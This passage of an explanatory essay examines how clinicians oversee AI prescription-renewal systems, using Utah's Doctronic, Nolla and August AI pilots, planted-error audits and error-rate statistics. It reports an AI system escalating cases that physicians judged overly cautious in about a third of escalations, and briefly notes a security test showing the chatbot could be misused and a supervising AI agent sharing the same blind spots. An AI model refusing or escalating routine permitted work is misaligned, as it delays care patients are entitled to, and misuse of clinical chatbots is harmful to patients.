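The Google study shows the same problem with real reviewers. They accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, but the independent panel judged that the reviewers had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. A doctor's agreement with the AI means more when she has recorded her own decision first, because the AI's proposal can't have influenced her. Even then, both may be wrong if they relied on the same incomplete record.

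**Planted errors.** To measure d, a clinic can insert invented cases with known errors into the queue. The software must keep these cases from reaching any pharmacy. The errors should resemble the system's real ones, including omissions such as a missing kidney test. The clinic can also add real errors found in later audits, with the patients' details changed.

Planting errors may also make doctors more alert. In the earlier example, one proposal in 200 was wrong, and only about 7% of the odd-looking proposals turned out to be errors. If the clinic adds 20 planted errors to 1,000 ordinary cases, that share rises to about 29%, so the doctor finds an error more often when she investigates an odd-looking proposal. She also has to review 20 extra cases, and she may resent being tested unless the clinic tells her beforehand.

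Twenty cases are too few to judge one doctor. If she catches 14 of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. Pooling the results of many doctors would give the clinic a much better estimate of how well its review process works.

The clinic should also check whether doctors' overrides are correct, because a doctor could achieve a high catch rate by rejecting nearly everything. Another clinician should judge a sample of rejected and changed proposals without knowing which version came from the AI. Everett and colleagues made a similar comparison of physicians' answers before and after they saw the AI's and revised their own. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so about four in five of the score changes were improvements.

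The second clinician needs to know why the doctor made the change, so that following a patient's informed wishes doesn't count as an error.

The clinic should measure how long doctors spend on each review. Very short reviews are a warning sign, especially if the doctor approved a high-risk drug without opening any linked records. Long reviews are less informative, since the doctor may have been interrupted or may have read the letter without taking it in. The clinic should also measure how long patients wait for a decision, which can be days even when the review takes two minutes.

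Better review matters only if it makes patients safer, so the clinic should count serious bleeds, strokes, emergency visits and days without needed medicine. If it counted only bleeds, a doctor who stopped every anticoagulant would score well. Serious injuries are rare, so measuring their rate takes a long time. If none of 3,000 renewals leads to one, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. The clinic also has to get this information from hospitals and patients.

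### The apixaban renewal on a better screen

Suppose the 78-year-old woman asks for her refill when she has ten days of tablets left. The AI system interviews her, collects the records it can access and prepares a screen for her doctor.

| Part of the screen | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Request | Apixaban for atrial fibrillation, same dose for three years, ten days' supply left |
| Records | Latest kidney test and weight with their dates, current medicines, recent hospital letters |
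| Her answers | What she typed about bleeding, falls, missed tablets and new painkillers, in her own words |
| Her wishes | Whether she wants to continue, and how she weighs a stroke against a serious bleed |
| Gaps | Records that the system couldn't reach, and questions she didn't answer |
| Proposal | Hidden until the doctor has recorded her own view |

The system asks the patient plain, specific questions about bleeding. Has she had black or bloody stools, blood in her urine, unusual bruises or a bad headache? Has she fallen or hit her head? Has she started taking aspirin or ibuprofen? It also asks whether she has been to a hospital since her last refill and whether anyone there told her to stop a medicine, because she may not think a treated stomach bleed is still relevant.

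It then asks whether anything has changed how she feels about the drug. It explains that apixaban lowers the risk of a stroke but raises the risk of a serious bleed, and asks her to say in her own words what could happen if she stopped. If she says nothing would happen because she feels fine, the screen shows her answer as a possible misunderstanding rather than a preference for stopping.

Some answers should take the case out of the ordinary queue. Signs of a stroke or of bleeding in the brain need emergency care, so the system should tell her to call an ambulance immediately and not wait for the doctor to open the screen. A clinician should call her the same day if she reports other bleeding, or if a hospital letter conflicts with the renewal. A clinician should also speak to her before deciding if:

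- her kidney test is out of date, or her weight or kidney function no longer fits the dose
- she wants to stop, or doesn't seem to understand what the drug is for
- the best choice changes within the plausible range of her risks or of how she weighs a stroke against a bleed
- the system can't reach an important record and her answers don't fill the gap

Suppose a patient answers "no" to every question about bleeding, but a letter from last month lists apixaban among the drugs the hospital stopped. The screen shows that line next to her answers, without a proposal from the AI system. The doctor calls her that day, learns that she has kept taking her old tablets since she came home, and tells her to stop while the doctor asks the hospital team when, or whether, to restart. The doctor and the hospital team then discuss with her how worried she is about another bleed and her risk of a stroke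 without the drug.

If the hospital's records aren't connected, the screen can only show that they are missing, but that still gives the doctor a reason to call the hospital or the woman. If the system wrongly treats its records as complete and the woman forgets to mention her hospital stay, her case will look like any other routine renewal, and the doctor will probably approve it.

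## When can prior approval be relaxed or dropped?

Hidden proposals, linked records and phone calls to patients all take clinicians' time, and the woman on apixaban can wait only until her tablets run out. Prior approval is worth keeping where it prevents more harm than the delay causes, but it is doubtful that it does so for some drugs.

### What approval costs

A patient can have a stroke while waiting for an anticoagulant to be approved, so delay carries a risk, as does the bleeding that a wrong approval can cause. In the trial figures that Devereaux and colleagues used, warfarin prevented about eight strokes per 100 patients over two years. If apixaban protects about as well, there will be roughly one extra stroke among 3,000 patients who each miss three days of it.

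Suppose clinicians approve 100,000 such renewals, and waiting makes one patient in ten miss three days of medication. That causes about 3.3 strokes. Suppose also that 500 of the proposals are wrong, that the clinicians catch 100, and that one wrong renewal in 20 leads to a serious bleed. Approval then prevents five bleeds. For patients who think a stroke is twice as bad as a bleed, the 3.3 strokes count as 6.6 bleeds, so approval does slightly more harm than good. All these numbers except the stroke figure are invented, and modest changes reverse the result. If clinicians caught 300 of the errors, approval would prevent 15 bleeds.

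A clinic can often avoid the delay that approval causes while still requiring approval. Utah is one of the states where a pharmacist can supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A patient there who is about to run out can therefore get her tablets this way while a doctor reads her case.

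National figures on missed medicines are less useful here than they look, because they also count doses missed for reasons other than a slow renewal. In its proposal, part of its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic cites an estimate of $100–300 billion a year in spending linked to missed medicines. The estimate comes from a 2017 article by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that summarises earlier work. Doctronic describes the money as direct health care expenses, while the state calls it avoidable in its memorandum. These claims differ because people who skip their tablets may also be poorer or sicker, and some of the spending would happen even if they took them.

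The shortage of clinicians is a better argument. The state's memorandum cites a 2023 estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Dan Liljenquist of the hospital group Intermountain Health says that up to 40% of today's providers will have retired by 2035 and that training isn't keeping pace. If he is right, sending every renewal to a clinician will make queues longer each year. But a renewal service mainly helps people who have lost their doctor, moved house or can't get an appointment. It does little for someone who has never seen a doctor, because she has no prescription to renew.

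It is also cheap. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal and $39 for a video visit with a physician.

### Insulin pumps and automatic order checks

Some patients already receive drug doses that no one approves individually. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin of a person with diabetes measures glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts an insulin pump's flow in response. In most systems the user still has to enter meals, because insulin works too slowly to control the rise in glucose after a large meal if the software waits for the sensor to detect it.

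In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues tested automated insulin delivery in 168 people aged 14 or over. The share of time that glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system, and stayed at 59% with a sensor and pump that lacked the automation. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose, but one person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by too little insulin.

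Insulin is a dangerous drug, so the safety of automated insulin dosing depends on how the task is set up. The software makes one kind of decision about one drug. It gets a new glucose measurement within minutes, so if it gives slightly too much insulin, it can detect the fall in glucose and cut the flow. A clinician sets up the pump for the patient beforehand, the software can't exceed preset limits, and an alarm alerts the user when glucose is too low. Requiring a clinician to approve each adjustment would make the system worse, because the approval would arrive after the patient's glucose had changed.

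No similar sensor shows whether the woman's apixaban dose is right, and she may feel well until she bleeds. The older drug warfarin fits this model better because a routine blood test shows how strongly it is acting. Patients dislike the test, but software could use its results to correct a dose.

In American hospitals, a pharmacist normally reviews a drug order before the first dose, but some hospitals let software release selected orders without this review, which is known as autoverification. A rule might release a single ordinary dose of paracetamol if the patient has no recorded allergy to it and no other order for the same drug, and send everything else to the pharmacist. This gives pharmacists more time to review orders for higher-risk drugs, such as chemotherapy and anticoagulants.

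Autoverification removes the pharmacist's review of an order, but a clinician has still chosen the drug for a patient in her care. An AI system that renews prescriptions on its own replaces the clinician's choice as well. A hospital's good experience with autoverification therefore supports sorting orders by risk, but it provides little evidence about whether a language model can make that choice.

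### How the Utah renewal pilot works

Doctronic's list has 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. It includes blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, inhalers, contraceptives, vitamins and ordinary painkillers. It leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and, supposedly, drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Clinical experts consulted by the state had some riskier drugs removed before the launch.

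A patient first proves her identity through an outside verification company, then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug, dose and name from the picture. The system then queries Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. After this check, the patient answers the eight groups of questions, which cover topics such as side effects, interactions and recent illness.

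If everything fits the guidelines, the system proposes a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It escalates if the case is complex, the information conflicts, or the patient's condition suggests a complication of the drug. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and must see a clinician in person or by video after a limited number of renewals.

Physicians' involvement is supposed to shrink in three phases. In phase one, they review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, they still review every renewal, but afterwards. In phase three, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

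Schedule B of the signed agreement sets phase one as the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and phase two as the next 1,000. It doesn't mention classes of medication, so phase one covers 250 patients in all unless the state amends the schedule in writing. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead describes phase one as the first 250 prescriptions in each class, and Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes it in much the same way.

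The difference matters for the woman on apixaban. The drug list has at least nine classes, so requiring 250 reviews for each class would mean at least 2,250 reviews before the system worked alone on all of them. If the requirement were 250 patients in total, spread evenly over 192 drugs, physicians would see about four renewals of apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel combined. Patients won't be spread evenly, but phase one could easily end with hardly any evidence about anticoagulants.

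The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no score that the system must reach to move to the next phase. By phase three, the measures include a customer satisfaction score. Satisfaction is worth measuring, but it is a poor guide to whether a prescription was appropriate, because a patient who gets her tablets in two minutes will probably be satisfied either way.

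### What the first results show

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

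For every 100 requests, that means:

| The AI's proposal | The physician agreed | The physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | About 66 | About 6, where more information was needed |
| Escalate (28) | About 19 | About 9, where the AI was overly cautious |

The 66 cases are the best evidence for relaxing approval, since physicians spent time on them and changed nothing. The nine unnecessary escalations also took time, though the state says it welcomes overcaution in a new system. The six cases matter most for safety because, in phase two, those patients would have had their tablets before a physician asked for the missing test. Most would probably have come to no harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that the disagreements so far carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk", and that it had received no reports of a serious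 safety incident.

These results have several weaknesses. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. The state has started an independent review. The physicians also relied on information the AI had gathered, so they and the AI may sometimes have agreed on a wrong decision.

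Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement and no adverse events. If Doctronic got from 91% to 97% by having a second reviewer recheck the disagreements, that reviewer must have sided with the AI in about two-thirds of them, and may well have been right to. But rechecking disagreements alone can only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecks the cases in which the first physician wrongly agreed. A fair second review would also include a random sample of the cases in which the first physician agreed.

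Later figures suggest the system helps fewer people than the 72% implies. Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter, according to company reports to the state that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Some of the other patients may have asked for a drug that wasn't on the list, failed the identity check or given up, so the two percentages may not describe the same group. To judge whether the pilot improves access, a state needs to find out what happened to the other 1,700 requests. Early on, the office said it had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough questions.

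The agreement took effect on 24 October 2025 for 12 months and could be extended once, by up to 12 more. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (1 December 2026) describes the pilot as still running under an agreement of this kind, which implies that the state extended the agreement. It is less clear whether the pilot has reached phase two. In July, AP reported that physicians were still reviewing every refill and that the company expected to fully automate refills soon.

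### The dispute over the pilot

The head of Utah's medical licensing board told AP that he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news. Under Schedule B, the board will receive Doctronic's benchmark results, a role that nobody seems to have discussed with it beforehand. AP also reports that none of the five specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor.

In their letter, the board members asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses and look for side effects and new interactions. AP dates the letter to March, but the state's reply dates it to 20 April, a day before the reply itself. In that reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and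 that physicians were approving every renewal. It invited the board to look at the pilot's data and at future proposals, and rebuked the members for writing the letter outside a public meeting.

The state's reply is a good defence of phase one, but the board feared that the AI would come to authorise refills without a clinician, which is the purpose of the later phases. Officials promised only that the system would have to be shown to be safe before those phases began, and didn't say what evidence would be enough.

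The board members had also warned against letting financial motives override patients' safety. Officials replied that the state has no financial interest in the outcome. That is a fair point about the state, but Doctronic earns its fee from renewals.

In May the state partly accepted the doctors' point about particular drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list, banning automatic renewals of short courses of steroids such as prednisone, and requiring a recent blood test for the water tablet chlorthalidone. HealthDay reports that the state has dropped two drugs from the list.

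These changes are hard to reconcile with another part of the same memorandum. The state considered requiring Doctronic either to obtain each patient's health record or to give her a free video appointment by her second visit, but instead chose to have the company recommend these steps and record why patients decline. One reason it gave was that the list already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most. But the list included apixaban and chlorthalidone, and the memorandum calls for laboratory results before either is renewed. The state also worried that a requirement would shut out patients with no previous doctor. Those patients could have met it with one free video appointment, so it would have excluded mainly people who refused the appointment. It would also have taken more of physicians' time, which is a valid but smaller objection.

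Michelle Mello, the Stanford professor who has criticised the pilot's evaluation plans, also warns of "scope creep". Once a system is in use, its maker may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. This is a serious problem for any plan that relaxes approval because of past results, since those results apply only to the version that produced them. Eric Bressman, the University of Pennsylvania doctor who wants states to license AI prescribers, told AP that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Human doctors have to pass examinations and complete supervised training before they treat patients alone, and phase one is a short version of that training.

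An outside security test also found that people who try to misuse the chatbot might succeed, though the state considers harm to typical users unlikely.

### Acne creams, new refills and heart disease

Utah's pilot with Nolla Health, which began in October 2026, goes further than Doctronic's because the AI starts treatment, but it is much narrower. HealthDay reports that the app can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, for mild to moderate acne. It scores the acne from images of the patient's face, takes a medical history and picks a treatment. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The app costs about $5 a month, while a dermatologist's visit typically costs $150 to $300.

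Physicians review the prescriptions from Nolla's AI beforehand for the first 100 patients and in weekly batches afterwards for the next 400. After that, they check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. According to Holland & Knight, two physicians review each case in the first phase, and the company can advance only if physicians agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions and the AI doesn't miss a single "hard stop", a reason why a patient shouldn't have the drug at all. Nolla met the licensing board before it got permission, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

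Stating the conditions in advance is a clear improvement on the Doctronic agreement. Two reviewers are also better than one if they work separately. But 100 patients are a weak test of the hard stops. If five of them had a reason not to use the cream, a system that misses 45% of such patients would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of catching all five. The company could learn far more by testing the app, before the next phase, on several hundred invented patients who each have a hard stop.

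A third company, August AI, may renew existing prescriptions for stable adults. Its system compares each request with Surescripts data and checks for interactions, gaps in treatment and signs of suicidal thoughts. The last check is sensible for antidepressant renewals. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that outside evaluators will take part in the new round of pilots. This answers one of the main complaints about Doctronic's trial, provided the evaluators can see patients' later hospital records and not just the companies' reports.

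ARPA-H, the US federal agency for high-risk health research, set up a programme called ADVOCATE to develop AI agents that help manage heart disease around the clock and to seek FDA authorisation for them. A second AI agent would supervise the one that deals with patients. The programme funds development but doesn't permit any system to prescribe. Software can supervise every decision without getting tired, which no clinician can do, but if both agents rely on the same records, the supervisor will also miss anything those records lack, such as a letter from a hospital.

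### How many good results are enough?

If physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error, the true error rate could still be well above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no error in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 250 cases, that chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%, so we can rule out rates much above 1.2% with reasonable confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit.

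| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 12 in 1,000 |
| 1,250 | 2.4 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Doctronic's first two phases together cover 1,250 patients. Even if no serious errors occurred in those phases, the system could still make two per 1,000 renewals. That rate would hardly matter for vitamin D, but it might for an anticoagulant, depending on how many of the errors led to a bleed or a stroke.

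The table also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only half, 250 clean reviews are compatible with a serious error rate of up to 2.4%. In general, the limit is about 3 / (n × d), where n is the number of clean reviews and d is the share of serious errors that reviewers catch. Careless reviewing therefore makes a system look safer, which leads to prior approval being dropped sooner.

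Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent care cases and reported no hallucinations, meaning invented clinical facts. By the same arithmetic, that result is compatible with a rate of up to six per 1,000 cases. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases, but urgent care is mostly about new complaints, so a good score there doesn't show that the system can recognise a renewal that a doctor should refuse. Even perfect results in 500 cases could not establish one founder's claim, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

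Once prior approval is dropped, audits find rare errors slowly. If one renewal in 1,000 contains a serious error, 10,000 renewals contain about ten. A 10% audit covers 1,000 of those renewals and finds one error on average, but more than a third of the time it finds none. At the pilot's pace of fewer than 600 completed renewals in nine months, 10,000 renewals would take more than 12 years. A 5% audit, the minimum under Doctronic's agreement, would need twice as many renewals to find one error on average.

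An audit can check a larger share of renewals for high-risk drugs than for others. If 50 of every 1,000 renewals are for high-risk drugs, physicians could read all 50 and 2% of the rest, or 69 cases. That is less work than a uniform 10% audit, in which they would read 100 cases but only about five of the high-risk ones. The pilot could easily have included this rule, since the state has already named the drugs it is concerned about.

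Results will accumulate faster as more companies take part, but the state can't simply add them together, because a clean record for August AI is no evidence about Doctronic's software. If Doctronic replaces its model after 1,250 good results, the count should start again, or at least the new model should first do as well as the old one on the old cases and a set of planted errors.

### Conditions for relaxing approval

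Insulin pumps, acne creams and Utah's prescription renewals suggest five conditions for relaxing or dropping prior approval. A mistake should be reversible, and someone should notice it in time to reverse it. The choice shouldn't depend on how the patient weighs one outcome against another, unless she has already decided how to weigh them. There should be enough evidence about the particular system, drug and kind of patient. And someone must have agreed to take responsibility for any harm.

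The first three depend mostly on the drug.

| | Can the patient undo a mistake? | How soon would anyone notice? | Are the values settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin adjustment by a pump | Partly, since the pump can cut the flow but not remove insulin already given | Within minutes | Mostly, by the glucose target chosen beforehand |
| Acne cream | Usually, by stopping | Within days or weeks | Yes, as the patient can judge the result herself |
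| Renewal of lisinopril for blood pressure | Usually | Within days if she measures her blood pressure, otherwise perhaps not for months | Mostly |
| Renewal of apixaban | Not after a stroke or serious bleed | Perhaps only when she is injured | Only until a bleed, a fall or a change of mind |

A clinic can sometimes add safeguards that make it easier to relax prior approval. A pharmacist quoted in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, but Doctronic's AI can't. The service could require a reading from a pharmacy or home monitor within the past month, and escalate the request if the reading was too high or too low. The renewal would then be somewhat more like an insulin adjustment, which also uses a measurement of the drug's effect and preset limits, though over minutes rather than weeks. The clinic could also shorten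 the supply. If the system renews a drug for 30 days at a time and repeats its questions before each renewal, a mistake lasts a third as long as it would with a 90-day supply.

These measures help less for apixaban, because the harm can come without warning. Clinicians could still review renewals afterwards, rather than approve them first, for some patients, such as those with a recent kidney test, complete hospital records and no bleeding, falls or new medicines. The system would first have to show over several thousand such cases that it finds the exceptions, and nobody has that evidence yet.

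Strength in one condition can't always make up for weakness in another. Excellent evidence can make up for slow feedback, because a system that almost never errs needs less correction. But the system can't learn how this woman feels about another bleed from any number of correct renewals, and a company's willingness to pay doesn't make a stroke reversible. A regulator should therefore be wary of combining the conditions into a single score.

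Utah may soon put some of this into law. Nonalgorithmic describes draft language that the state's AI office published in November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session. A review would count as "meaningful" only if a licensed provider evaluated the specific output for the specific patient before it reached the patient, and had the authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or letting a decision proceed unless a clinician stops it wouldn't count. Neither would a review by a clinician with too many cases, too little time or too little information, such as the doctor who approves 120 renewals in two hours.

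Systems that act before a meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's. Anyone who controls such a system could be sued for malpractice, as a health care provider can, and a patient could recover her full losses from any one of the controllers. This would largely meet the condition that someone must be accountable. Liability might also extend to a hospital that only configured the software, which would make hospitals careful about what they install.

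When a clinician acts on an AI's wrong output, the draft would presume that she met the standard of care if the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. This is fair to a doctor who never had the discharge letter, but it also makes her safer from a lawsuit when the system shows her less. The hospital gets no such protection for how it chose and set up the system, so it would still have a reason to connect the records.

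Experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors have reason to worry about overruling an AI. Nonalgorithmic cites a Brown University study in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. The figure fell to 48.8% when jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In another study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. If juries treat prescribing the same way, publishing a system's error rate and having doctors record their own view before seeing the AI's would protect doctors as well as patients.

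The draft may change before it becomes a bill, but as it stands, it offers no permanent way to drop approval. A system that renewed lisinopril flawlessly for years would still need a temporary agreement to continue, while an insulin pump that adjusts a far more dangerous drug has ordinary permission to be sold. Legislators could instead let a system earn lasting permission for a named list of drugs, and withdraw that permission for any drug when an audit finds a serious error or the company changes the model.
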